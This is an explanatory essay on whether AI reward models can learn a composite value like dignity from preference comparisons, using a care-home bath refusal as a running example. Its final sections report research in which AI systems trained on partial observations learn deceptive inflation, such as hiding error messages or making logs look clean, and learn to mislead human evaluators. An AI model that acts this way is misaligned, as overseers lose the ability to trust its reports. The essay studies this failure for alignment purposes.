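# Learning composite human values such as dignity from preference data

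## What dignity is taken to mean, and how machines learn from preferences

Developers train many AI systems on preference data, which are records of which of two or more options a person judged better. The method suits goals that people can recognise but struggle to define, and dignity is a hard case. Philosophers, lawyers and nurses all use the word but disagree about what it means, and no instrument measures dignity. On some accounts, it is a composite good, one whose presence depends on several other goods, called its parts. One question in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is whether a system could learn such a value from people's choices and would then value its parts for the right reasons.

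Suppose a care home uses an AI assistant to advise staff, and a carer asks it what to do when a resident who needs help with washing refuses her bath. Staff could go ahead because the bath is on the rota, talking to her kindly throughout. They could also leave her alone, then come back in the evening and ask whether she would rather wash at the basin with the door shut. The choice affects at least three parts of dignity: control (the resident decides whether, when and how she washes), privacy (who sees her undressed, and who hears about it) and respectful treatment (how staff speak to her and handle her). A response can easily protect one of these without the others. Bathing her kindly against her will is courteous but leaves her no control, while a carer who accepts the refusal and then complains about it in the corridor gives her control but little privacy or respect.

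Professional codes would give the assistant's designers limited help. *Dignity in the care of older people*, a literature review, found that nursing codes agree that nurses must respect dignity but do not spell out what this requires. But the legal scholar Oscar Schachter, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* entry, observed that people generally assume they can recognise a violation of dignity in a concrete case even if they cannot define the term. If they are right, a nurse who could never write down a theory of dignity could still supply good training data by choosing between two responses. This is still an assumption, however, and what the nurse would be recognising depends on what dignity is.

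### What the word might name

The best-known account of dignity comes from Immanuel Kant. It holds that persons, unlike things, have a worth that nothing else can equal, because they can reason and choose for themselves. Others must therefore always treat them as ends and never merely as means. Some recent scholars think this misreads Kant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but it is the reading that matters in medical ethics. On this view, according to *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life Debates*, a person cannot lose any of her dignity.

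This is a problem for anyone who wants a machine to promote dignity. The philosopher Suzy Killmister argued in *Dignity*, a 2010 article on medical ethics, that if nobody can lose dignity, then neither torture nor a squalid hospital ward can take it away. An assistant whose goal was to increase the resident's Kantian worth would likewise have nothing to do, because no response to the refused bath could change that worth.

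The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron proposed a solution in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2009), which is to separate a person's status from the demand that others recognise it. Someone who is legally free can still be held in chains, and the chains are an outrage because she is legally free. Likewise, the resident's dignity stays constant while the staff's regard for it varies. Philosophers call the fitting attitude recognition respect, which means giving a fact about a person its proper weight in deciding what to do, and ruling out some actions because of it. So the assistant could learn to score how well a response respects dignity, which can vary even if dignity itself cannot.

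Waldron's view of the status itself is less metaphysical than Kant's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes dignity to be the old idea of high rank, which modern societies have extended to everyone. People of low rank won the rights of people above them, and those rights define what the rank means. This suggests a rough test for the care home, which is whether staff would treat someone of high rank the same way. Nobody would bathe a duchess against her will to keep to a rota, or discuss her body in the corridor. Critics dispute Waldron's further claim that dignity belongs to law before it belongs to morality, but that dispute makes little difference to the bath case.

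Barclay (2017) developed a related view in *Dignitarian medical ethics* from reading what patients say about their care. On this view, people confer dignity on one another by treating each other as having equal status, and healthcare settings often deny the sick and frail this treatment. The staff could therefore deprive the resident of dignity, which is not possible on Kant's account.

Killmister's work shows the internal structure of the idea most clearly. Her 2010 article defined dignity as the inherent capacity to uphold one's principles. Almost nothing destroys this capacity, but illness or other people can prevent a person from acting on it, which results in humiliation. For example, when hospital staff leave a patient half naked on a trolley, she is forced to abandon standards of decency that she keeps every day. By 2020 Killmister had moved to a theory with three strands, described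 in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book, *Contours of Dignity*. Personal dignity is holding oneself to norms that it is ennobling to keep and disgraceful to break. Social dignity is being held to such norms by one's community. Status dignity is membership of a category, such as human being, that calls for respectful treatment. Each strand is open to the same three general forms of injury, which makes nine in total.

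These strands are kinds of dignity, and they do not match one to one with control, privacy and respectful treatment. Privacy in the bathroom involves all of the strands, because it protects the resident's own standard of modesty and how others in the home see her, and because staff owe it to any adult. This matters for learning because people can value a single part for more than one reason.

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in *Dignity is a useless concept* (2003), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, that appeals to dignity are either vague restatements of more precise notions or slogans that add nothing. In her view, the word means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. If dignity is only autonomy, the assistant's designers can train on control alone.

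Killmister replied with cases where patients' dignity changes although their control stays the same. Patients describe overcrowding as a violation of their dignity, but a crowded ward limits their autonomy only in the weak sense that they would rather not be there. The same procedure can humiliate one patient and not another, even when both had equal say over it. The only difference may be that someone shielded one of them from public view. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* adds the example of voluntary slavery. If respecting a person's worth were the same as respecting her autonomy, freely chosen slavery would not in itself violate her dignity, a conclusion only some libertarians would accept.

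These replies are convincing against the claim that dignity is autonomy. They are weaker against Macklin's other phrase, "respect for persons", which is broad enough to include privacy and courtesy. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020) reviewed the responses to her editorial and found that some had misconstrued her claim. A careful defender of Macklin could accept every example above, list control, privacy and respectful treatment, and say that the word "dignity" adds nothing to the list. For machine learning, that is a substantive assumption, because it implies that a system with the right list of parts would lose nothing if its designers left out dignity itself.

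The accounts disagree on whether dignity is composite. For Kant, it is a worth grounded in rational agency alone, and it does not come in degrees. For Barclay, it is equal status, a single condition that staff can meet or breach in many ways. On Macklin's narrower reading, it is only autonomy. Waldron also treats dignity as a single status, a rank whose content is a bundle of rights, and Killmister divides it into strands that can each be injured, so on both views dignity has something like parts. This disagreement matters less than it first appears to, because the assistant has to judge how the resident is treated. On every account except the reduction to autonomy, control, privacy and respectful treatment all plausibly bear on whether a response respects the resident. Respectful treatment in this broad sense is a composite good even where dignity is not, though this leaves open how its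 parts combine.

A resident with advanced dementia may be unable to form the principles that Killmister's 2010 definition of dignity requires, and Killmister conceded that the definition would exclude some people. She also suggested, with some doubt, that a person's interest in not being humiliated might outlast their awareness of it. *Dignity as recognition respect* goes further and argues that the word "dignity" can properly apply to people who are not agents. Two conscientious nurses could disagree about this and so make opposite choices about the same bath. The data would record their choices but would not show that they disagreed about who has dignity rather than about bathing.

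### From choices to scores

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. This works well when a rule can supply the reward. A game of Go has a winner, for example, and a program can check many mathematical answers. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that most of what language models write has no such reward, so developers must construct one from human data. A suggestion about a refused bath, for instance, has no rule to score it.

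Comparison is the usual way to get that data because, as Lambert explains in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. For the care home, a nurse would read a description of the refusal with two suggested responses side by side, and mark the one that better respects the resident's dignity. She makes one overall judgment and doesn't score the parts. Some interfaces also let her record how strong her preference is, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no tie, which forced a choice. Lambert reports that almost everyone then reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected". This discards the strength of the nurse's preference, and her reason for it was never recorded.

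A reward model is a model that learns from preference data to give each option a score, and the score then serves as the training target for the AI system. To get from choices to scores, developers rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses. The probability that a person chooses A over B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

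Suppose the model gives a score of 3 to coming back in the evening and 1 to going ahead with the bath. The gap is 2, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the evening visit with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and reversing the two scores would give 12%.

Training works in the opposite direction, from known choices to unknown scores. It adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The standard penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With a gap of 2, the penalty is about 0.13 if the rater chose the evening visit and 2.13 if she chose the rota. Choices to which the model gave a low probability therefore change the scores most.

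The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. This is awkward for a value like dignity, because a reward model can rank two responses that would both humiliate the resident without indicating that the higher-scoring one is still unacceptable. The gap also measures how consistently people choose, not how much is at stake. If 88% of raters prefer one polite phrasing to another, and 88% prefer asking the resident to forcing her, each set of comparisons taken alone gives the same gap of 2.

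According to Lambert, the single reward score depends on helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's culture and the interface she used. The theoretical justification for combining all this on one scale is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, which holds only for preferences that satisfy certain axioms. One of these is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Lambert thinks essentially none of the axioms hold in practice, because people's preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and are sometimes circular. Circular preferences seem especially likely for goods with several parts. A rater might prefer A to B because it leaves the resident more control, B to C because it is more private, and C to A because it is more courteous. No three scores can represent these preferences, since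 r(A) would have to be larger than itself.

Once the reward model exists, developers train the assistant to produce responses that it scores highly. The learned objective of either system is what the reward model actually scores highly or what the assistant actually pursues, and this may differ from what anyone intended. Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy a proxy for a proxy, because developers check how well the model predicts people's choices, but they want an assistant that behaves well.

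The refused bath shows how the gap could open up unnoticed. If the preferred response had the bathroom door closed in every training pair where privacy made a difference, a reward model could fit those choices equally well by favoring closed doors or by favoring protection from exposure that the resident would find shaming. These approaches would give different results for a resident who panics in closed rooms and asks for the door to stay open with a screen across it. A model has learned the reason for valuing privacy only if it scores privacy as that reason requires, including in cases unlike those in training. Can it learn the reasons behind dignity's components from overall judgments, or must designers name the components?

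A second difficulty is that raters can't observe everything that matters to dignity. On Killmister's account, the standards that count are the resident's own, and whether she feels humiliated is a hidden variable, which means that it affects what people value but isn't part of what they observe. She may know how she feels but be unable or unwilling to say. The nurse who compares two responses can only guess, perhaps accurately. It is therefore unclear what a system can learn about a good that nobody who supplies its training data observes.

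## Deciding how dignity depends on its parts

Training a model on the nurses' choices requires an assumption about how control, privacy and respectful treatment combine. The simplest is a weighted sum, which multiplies each part's score, from 0 to 1, by a fixed weight and adds the results. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for control, 0.3 for privacy and 0.2 for respectful treatment. Coming back in the evening and letting the resident wash as she prefers, with the door shut, scores 1. Bathing her against her will, but kindly and behind a closed door, scores 0.5. Accepting her refusal and then gossiping about it in the corridor also scores 0.5, all for control, so the sum rates these two failures as equally bad.

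A weighted sum is easy to learn because it needs only one weight per part. With three parts, each either present or absent, it needs three weights, while a learner that assumed no structure would need evidence about all eight combinations. With ten parts, the sum needs ten weights, and the unstructured learner would need evidence about 1,024 combinations. The drawback of a weighted sum is that gains in some parts can make up for any loss in another.

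Many people would reject this kind of trade-off in the worst cases. If staff hold the resident down and strip her for a bath, no amount of courtesy makes up for it. A threshold structure ranks any response with a grave violation below every response without one, and considers the other parts of dignity only when comparing responses that avoid such violations. A weighted sum can act like a threshold if the penalty for a grave violation is large enough. For example, if everything else adds up to at most 1, a penalty of 2 ranks every response with a grave violation below all the others. This fails when other benefits can add up to more than the penalty. If forcing one bath spares ten other residents a discomfort worth 0.3 each, the total benefit of 3 outweighs the penalty of 2.

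Thresholds are also hard to learn from comparisons. Choices between two gentle ways of offering a bath don't show where the threshold lies. If every rater always rejects the violation, training keeps widening the gap between the scores, because no finite gap gives a probability of exactly 100% under the Bradley-Terry formula. The final penalty then depends on when the developers stop training rather than on the raters' judgments.

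In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore described another way to depart from a simple sum, arguing that the value of a whole bears no regular proportion to the values of its parts. His example is the consciousness of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and consciousness alone adds little, since people are conscious of many things to no great benefit. Yet being aware of the beautiful object is very valuable. Moore called such wholes "organic". Dignity could be organic too, with its parts combining to make the whole better or worse than their separate values suggest. Choosing when to wash may be worth little to the resident if anyone passing can watch, and much more behind a closed door. Two small slights, such as a pet name and a failure to knock, might together be more degrading than the sum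 of their separate effects.

*On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle, and Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, calls summation the simplest answer to a parallel question, how the value of a life depends on the value of its days. Moore also insisted that a part has the same value inside the whole as outside it, so any extra value belongs to the whole. The parts could instead become more valuable when they occur together. The designers don't need to decide which description is right. If control and privacy are each worth nothing alone and 1 together, the total is 1 on both descriptions, and people's choices depend on the total.

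### Parts or signs

In all of these structures, the parts make up dignity, but they might instead be signs of it. Suppose staff who regard the resident as an equal are more likely to ask before washing her, shut the door and speak politely. If dignity consists in being regarded as an equal, that regard is a common cause of all three behaviours. Barclay's account of dignity as equal status is the closest to this view.

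Questionnaire designers call measures like a thermometer reflective indicators, because they depend on the thing measured. When the thing measured depends on the indicators instead, they are called formative. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, say that formative indicators directly affect the latent variable, which nobody observes directly. They acknowledge that this contradicts the predominant view and call their paper a minority report. Most standard tools, including factor analysis and reliability theory, assume reflective indicators.

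Treating the parts of dignity as if they were signs of it could damage a dataset. Signs of a single underlying quality, called reflective indicators, should rise and fall together, so a designer might drop an item that correlates poorly with the rest. If some care homes have courteous staff but no locks on the bathrooms, privacy may correlate poorly with courtesy. Dropping privacy does little harm if it is one of several signs of dignity, but if it is a part of dignity, the dataset will no longer cover the whole value. Correlations alone cannot show whether privacy is a sign or a part, because parts may happen to correlate and imperfect signs may not.

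An automatic closer on the bathroom door would separate the two ideas better. If privacy is a part of dignity, the closer gives every resident more dignity. If the closed door was only a sign of how staff regard the resident, the closer improves nothing, and a closed door no longer indicates their attitude. An assistant trained to produce signs of regard would recommend door closers and polite scripts to staff who still thought of residents as a chore. The bath seems to involve both a part of dignity and signs of regard. A closed door protects the resident from being seen, whatever the carer thinks of her, while a courteous phrase matters partly as evidence of the carer's attitude.

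Formative models also differ on whether the parts fully determine the whole. In some, dignity is nothing more than a fixed combination of the listed parts, which suits the defender of Macklin who keeps the list and drops the word "dignity". Others add an error term for whatever the list leaves out. If the listed parts could not explain some of the nurses' choices, that would be some evidence that the list is missing something, although the nurses might just have been inconsistent.

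### When a weighted sum is legitimate

Decision analysts have worked out when preferences permit a sum. The central condition is mutual preferential independence, which belongs to the theory that Keeney and Raiffa presented in their 1976 textbook. Divide the parts into any two groups, Y and Z. Hold Z fixed at some level z, and suppose a person likes y′ at least as much as y″. Independence requires her to keep that preference at every other level of Z:

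if (y′, z) ≽ (y″, z) for one z, then (y′, z) ≽ (y″, z) for every z

Here ≽ means "is at least as good as", and the condition must hold for every way of dividing the parts.

A nurse might prefer letting the resident choose her bath time, even though the only bathroom free then has a broken lock, to imposing a time when one with a working lock is free. If the nurse prefers this when the carer is polite but reverses her choice when the carer is contemptuous, because being exposed to a contemptuous person is worse, her trade-off between control and privacy depends on respectful treatment. No set of fixed weights can then reproduce her preferences. Designers could discover this before they train anything, since *Preference Conditions for Multiattribute Value Functions* gives a procedure for testing whether the conditions that allow a simple formula hold.

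Passing the test does not quite guarantee that dignity can be modeled as a sum over its parts. Standard theorems also assume solvability, roughly that a change in one part can always be offset exactly by adjusting another. Gonzales points out in *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components* that this assumption excludes applications with discrete variables, such as whether a door is open or shut. He also gives an example in which independence holds without implying another condition that every sum must satisfy.

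Another gap concerns strength of preference. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) observes that some papers justify a sum by citing independence alone, without the assumptions about strength of preference needed to make differences between scores meaningful. Suppose control and privacy each range from 0.1 to 1, and a response's true value is their product. Adding the logarithms of the two scores ranks all responses in the same order, so rankings alone cannot show whether the parts add or multiply. That may be harmless while the assistant only ranks ways of giving a bath, but it matters when the assistant weighs dignity against something else, because the choice then depends on the size of a loss.

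Suppose designers use a sum even though dignity is worth 1 if control and privacy are both present and 0 otherwise. Independence fails, because adding control raises dignity only when privacy is present. If the four cases occur equally often, the additive formula with the smallest squared error is −0.25 + 0.5 × control + 0.5 × privacy.

| Control | Privacy | True value | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
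| Absent | Absent | 0 | −0.25 |
| Present | Absent | 0 | 0.25 |
| Absent | Present | 0 | 0.25 |
| Present | Present | 1 | 0.75 |

A response can also offer a comfort, such as a warm room, worth 0.4 on the same scale. A response that offers only control has a true value of 0, while one that offers only the comfort has a true value of 0.4. The additive formula gives 0.25 to the first and 0.15 to the second, so it ranks them in the wrong order. The same happens for any comfort worth more than 0 and less than 0.5.

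The error would be easy to miss. Among the original four cases, raters' only preference is for having both parts over anything else. The formula predicts this correctly and is wrong only on ties, where it predicts a preference that raters don't have. A developer who measured accuracy only on pairs where raters had a preference would therefore report 100%, and the error would appear only when cases were compared with some other good.

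The example still holds, in a weaker form, if control without privacy is worth something. If each part alone is worth 0.2 and the two together are worth 1, the best additive fit is −0.15 + 0.5 × control + 0.5 × privacy, and it misranks comforts worth between 0.2 and 0.5. The usual fix is an interaction term, a weight on having both parts together. *A Fractional Hypercube Decomposition Theorem for Multiattribute Utility Functions* derives the independence conditions for several formulas of this kind and for the plain sum. A weight of 1 on the combination and 0 on each part alone fits the original example perfectly. But if staff who give control nearly always give privacy too, the data will contain few cases that distinguish the combination from its parts. Methods that fit weights have this problem however carefully the designers name the parts.

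### What it takes to inherit a reason

A model could combine the parts of dignity correctly but still value one of them for the wrong reason. For example, a reward model might simply favour closed doors. A model values a part for the right reason if it passes three tests, each of which researchers can turn into pairs of responses for the model to score.

A model can be tested on cases where privacy is present but the reason for it is absent. Suppose a resident has spent the day alone, looks forward to her bath as a chance to talk, and asks the carer to stay. Leaving her alone with the door closed would count as privacy on a checklist, but it wouldn't protect her from anything she minds. A model that has learned why privacy matters should not treat the closed door as adding to her dignity.

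Philosophers discuss such cases under holism about reasons, the view that a consideration can favour an action in one case and count for nothing, or against it, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a remark's being funny as a reason to make it. The fact that the remark would also offend may defeat that reason, a receptive audience enables it, and an overly sombre mood may strengthen it. Jackson's *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016) discusses Jonathan Dancy's example that having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it, but not if the book turns out to be stolen. A defeated reason contributes nothing, whereas an outweighed reason still counts for or against the action. A model might therefore choose correctly for the lonely resident only because it gives company a large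 weight, and still treat the closed door as a benefit when nothing else is at stake.

Another test checks whether the model recognizes unusual ways of protecting a part of dignity. For the resident who panics in closed rooms, a screen across an open doorway should score as highly on privacy as a closed door does for other people. Control has similar cases. A resident who cannot speak after a stroke may have written down years earlier that she likes to bathe in the evening. Staff who follow her note respect her control without asking her what she wants, and a model that had learned to reward questions would miss this.

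The remaining test uses a case where two parts of dignity conflict. Suppose a resident prefers to wash in the evening, but the home's private bathroom is free only in the morning, so she would have to use a shared one. Control favours the evening and privacy favours the morning. A resident who would find the shared bathroom mortifying should probably get the morning slot, and one who doesn't care who sees her should get the evening. A model with fixed weights on "chosen time" and "private room" gives both residents the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. Staff could avoid many such conflicts by explaining the options and letting the resident decide, but not when the resident can no longer weigh them.

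Designers could try to pass these tests through their choice of definitions. If they define privacy as protection from exposure that the resident would mind, then the lonely resident behind her closed door gains no privacy, and privacy can keep a fixed weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some opponents of holism doing the same thing by combining the enablers and defeaters into one larger reason. It also describes the worry that reasons made of so many facts may seldom recur, which would leave a learner with few examples of each. The definition also relies on a hidden variable, since somebody has to know what the resident would mind.

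If T. M. Scanlon's buck-passing account of value applies to dignity, a scheme that scores control, privacy and respectful treatment and then adds a bonus for dignity counts the same reasons twice. On this account, as *The Buck-Passing Account of Value* (2009) quotes it, being good does not itself provide a reason to respond to a thing. To be good is to have other properties that provide such reasons. Scanlon's claim is about goodness in general, so applying it to dignity takes a further step. If it does apply, the reason to knock on a resident's door is that the resident might otherwise be seen undressed, and the fact that knocking is dignified adds no further reason.

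This resembles Macklin's complaint that the word "dignity" adds nothing, but the word can still be useful. Asking a nurse which response better respects dignity directs her attention to a particular group of reasons, even if dignity is not a further reason itself.

Buck-passing implies much less about learning. It does not imply that the parts contribute additively, because the property that provides the reason might be having control and privacy together. It also does not show that three parts are enough. Designers may not need to name the parts, because a good nurse's overall judgment already responds to the reasons and a model might recover them from enough of her judgments. But the model might instead predict her judgments from a correlate such as the position of the door. *The Buck Passing Account of Value*, a similarly titled work on Derek Parfit's version of the view, calls buck-passing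 a meta-ethical thesis that should have no substantive implications for theories of what is right. Buck-passing is therefore unlikely to settle how a reward model generalises.

### Whether there is a pattern to learn

All of this assumes that the cases that respect dignity, or respect privacy, share something a learner could find. John McDowell questioned this in 1981. Leaving a patient half naked on a trolley, discussing her body in the corridor, and spooning food into her mouth without a word all violate her dignity, but physically they have little in common. McDowell claimed that however long such a list grows, there may be no way to group exactly those cases without using the evaluative concept. Someone outside the evaluative outlook could then memorise the list and still be unable to extend it. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, gives the example of an elderly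 man who dances in colourful costume before his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see filial piety, but a foreigner might watch several performances, notice everything they share, and still not know why the concept applies.

McDowell accepted that two cases cannot differ in value unless they differ in some other way. This guarantees that some true generalisation links the facts to the verdicts. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that such generalisations are not principles, partly because they are very long lists of alternatives, full of irrelevant detail. A model that stored every judged bath with its verdict would have a generalisation like this, but could not use it to judge a new bath.

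Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). In their opening example, we judge an action wrong because it broke a promise, then right when we learn that breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. Each judgment depends on the descriptive facts. As Tsu sets out their argument, people learn a concept from a limited number of examples, yet they can apply it to new cases. The best explanation, they say, is that the cases share a pattern that people have learned to recognize. The pattern may be enormously complex and take the form of a list of alternatives, as when every game has at least one of several features but no feature is shared by all games. Without any pattern, it would be incredible that people apply the word so consistently.

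Tsu offers other explanations of this competence. Eleanor Rosch's experiments suggest that people learn the features of typical members of a category, which is why they identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one. People may also learn defaults, such as that birds fly, along with the exceptions. Or the unity may come from people's shared interests and reactions rather than from the things they classify. People also apply "jade" consistently to two minerals with different structures and chemistry, although a defender of patterns could answer that being either mineral is itself a pattern, though an uninteresting one.

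These replies weaken the claim that a pattern *must* exist, but under most of them a machine would still have something to learn. Defaults with exceptions are close to what the test of the lonely resident requires. Prototypes are less reassuring, because a learner that judged baths by their resemblance to typical baths would do well on ordinary cases but badly on unusual ones, which all three tests use.

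McDowell's side has its own weakness. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, notes that McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice and gave no positive argument that outside patterns are absent. A pattern too complex for anyone to state would still be a pattern. Väyrynen adds that this absence of patterns, if real, probably extends to many non-evaluative words. For example, psychological terms such as "pain" may also lack a unifying pattern in non-psychological terms.

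McDowell's argument is a problem for a designer who tries to specify dignity through door positions and decibel levels, because those descriptions are meant to make sense to people who don't share the outlook behind the concept. It is much less of a problem for a language model that has learned from people's own uses of words like "humiliating" and then trains on nurses' choices, since both express the outlook that McDowell thought necessary. Dividing dignity into named parts such as "respectful" doesn't avoid the problem either, because "respectful" both describes and evaluates, which makes it what philosophers call a thick concept. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts, 2011) argues that anyone who thinks such concepts can't be reduced to a description plus an evaluation must also accept that the things they apply to share no non-evaluative pattern.

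Jackson, Pettit and Smith also conclude only that a pattern exists. A few thousand comparisons may not be enough to identify it, because many patterns fit any finite set of choices. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, offer something closer to what a learner needs. They accept holism but argue that moral skill is possible only if a finite number of considerations can serve as reasons, with a finite number of enablers and defeaters operating in regular ways. Their critics reply that practical wisdom may be a more modest skill, one that applies widely but can fail in utterly novel circumstances. *Mind, morals, and reasons* (1996) used early research on neural networks to defend a similar middle position, that moral knowledge is general but poorly described by exceptionless rules.

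Both sides of the original dispute assume that people are competent with the concept. Tsu mentions experimental work suggesting that people may instead have a mixed set of dispositions to make incoherent moral judgments, though he thinks the results are open to interpretation. In the case of dignity, the two nurses who disagree about whether a resident with advanced dementia can be humiliated might each follow a learnable pattern, but a model trained on their pooled choices could learn a compromise that neither of them would recognise.

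## Collecting judgments about something nobody can observe directly

Nurses who agreed completely about dignity could still supply misleading data, because they would be judging descriptions of care. Suppose a nurse compares two ways of organising baths using the incident log for each, but can't observe what any resident felt. Other things being equal, she will prefer the one with fewer logged incidents, and a reward model trained on her choices will learn to give logs with fewer incidents higher scores. This helps residents only if fewer incidents were logged because fewer residents felt humiliated.

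### What a choice points to

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described the general problem in *The Pointers Problem*. People's values are about things in their own picture of the world. The nurse, for example, infers humiliation from residents' faces, words and silences. She wants residents, including those she will never meet, to actually be free of it, and believing that they were wouldn't be enough for her. But her choices can reflect only what she believes.

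Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide is under way in a remote country, but few of the pictures show any sign of it, so he ranks that world about as high as a peaceful one. When the pictures do include mass graves, usually in a news broadcast, he ranks the world low. A system that learned from these rankings could end up avoiding only the atrocities that reach the news.

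Asking people about actions instead of pictures would fix the problem only if they could predict what each action would lead to. Nurses would then choose between two bathing policies without seeing any logs. But a nurse might not foresee that a bonus for incident-free months would stop staff from logging incidents. Some actions may not even fit into a person's picture of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one.

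The AI system also has its own model of the world, which may contain no variable that matches what the nurse cares about. If the system uses her model instead, it takes on her mistakes. Wentworth's extreme example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. A similar case arises in care homes when a carer shuts the door before washing a resident who has just died, so that the resident won't be embarrassed. If nobody is left to feel embarrassed, it's unclear what an assistant should protect on the carer's behalf.

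These cases need different remedies. If the nurse doesn't know that a carer laughed during a bath, better records would help. If she knows everything that happened but mistakes a resident's silence for contentment, more records of silence won't help, and somebody must correct her belief or allow for it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a person who can read every line of a mathematical proof and still not know whether it is correct. Neither records nor corrections would settle the case of the dead resident, because people have to decide what the concept covers.

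Wentworth accepts that many concepts have counterparts in the world. "Tree" refers to a pattern that even an alien could discover, because examining one tree reveals something about others. Humiliation is probably such a pattern too. A resident who felt humiliated on Monday is more likely to refuse her bath on Thursday or to tell her daughter that she wants to leave, so representing humiliation would help a system predict people's behaviour.

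A review published with the essay replies that people revise their picture of the world as they learn. In the review's formal proposal, every more detailed theory of the world comes with a map back to the person's original concepts, which determine what each situation is worth. For example, a nurse who studied the neuroscience of shame could still say which brain states count as humiliation. The review leaves open what happens when two theories predict the same observations but differ about the hidden facts, as is usually the case with a resident who says nothing.

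A large language model is less likely to lack a counterpart to a judge's concept, because it learns from vast amounts of human writing and so probably represents humiliation already. Lang and Forré propose using such models to work out which concepts judges have and what the judges believe. Their proposal, which they call preliminary, draws on research with sparse autoencoders, tools that translate a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The model's features would not have to match the nurse's one by one, as long as a linear map could recover hers from them.

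Even if training on a nurse's choices works, it may reward the wrong concept. A capable model probably represents both "the resident feels humiliated" and "a nurse reading this would think the resident feels humiliated". The nurse's choices always reflect her impression, which may be wrong about the resident's feelings. When the two differ, training favours her impression.

### A home with a short log

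Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what happens when judges see only part of what an AI system does. In their setting, the system has access to the full course of events, s, while the judge receives only an observation, o, such as a log. She forms beliefs about what happened, written B(s | o), and values the observation at the average of the true values G(s), weighted by those beliefs:

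V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over every s

Her choices then follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with V in place of the score. Standard training assumes she saw s itself. Even with unlimited data, it therefore learns how good an event looks to her, and it trains the AI system to make events look good.

Suppose 10% of residents feel humiliated under policy A and staff log every case. Under policy B, 30% feel humiliated but staff log only a fifth of cases.

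| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who feel humiliated | 10% | 30% |
| Residents whose humiliation appears in the log | 10% | 6% |
| Estimate by a judge who trusts the log | 10% | 6% |
| Estimate by a judge who knows the logging rates | 10% | 30% |

Suppose a score drops by 1 point for every 10 percentage points of humiliation, and the logged rates are 10% for A and 6% for B. A judge who trusts the log scores A at −1 and B at −0.6, so she picks B about 60% of the time. A judge who knows that staff under B log only a fifth of cases divides 6% by 0.2 and gets 30%. She scores B at −3 and still scores A at −1, so she picks A about 88% of the time.

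Suppose a learner has the true rates and models the trusting judge as having them too. She tends to prefer 30% humiliation to 10%, so the simplest fit is that humiliation is good, adding 0.2 in value for every 10 percentage points. A learner that modeled her as trusting the log would instead attribute her choice to the difference between 10% and 6%. It would recover the correct penalty of 1 for every 10 points, apply it to the true rates and choose A. Designers can therefore learn the right value from a mistaken judge if they know what her mistake was.

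The judge doesn't need the exact logging rate to choose between the policies. Six entries per 100 residents under policy B imply 6 cases if staff log everything, 10 if they log 60%, and 60 if they log 10%. Policy A is better whenever staff under B log less than 60% of cases, so even a rough audit could be enough to decide.

Policy B is an example of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. On average, it makes the judge overestimate results by more than the best policy does, and it looks better to her. She underestimates humiliation by 24 points under B and not at all under A. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. In the paper's example, an assistant installing software can suppress error messages, and training favours doing so if the user isn't suspicious enough of a clean log.

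The other failure, overjustification, is making the real outcome worse in order to look better to the judge. Suppose a suspicious judge assumes every home logs only a third of its cases, so she reads A's 10% as 30%. Under policy C, a second staff member watches every bath and keeps a count that the judge trusts. Being watched raises the share of residents who feel humiliated to 15%, but the judge prefers C because 15% is less than the 30% she assumes under A. Policy C corrects her overestimate but leaves residents worse off. This failure is a particular risk with dignity because checking whether someone's privacy is respected can itself invade it.

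Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur when each course of events always produces the same observation, the truly best policy is not among those that look best, and the policy that training selects is not truly best. In an experiment reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong, which suggests that the concern is practical. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers, or programs that passed every test, correctness rose but human approval rose only slightly or fell.

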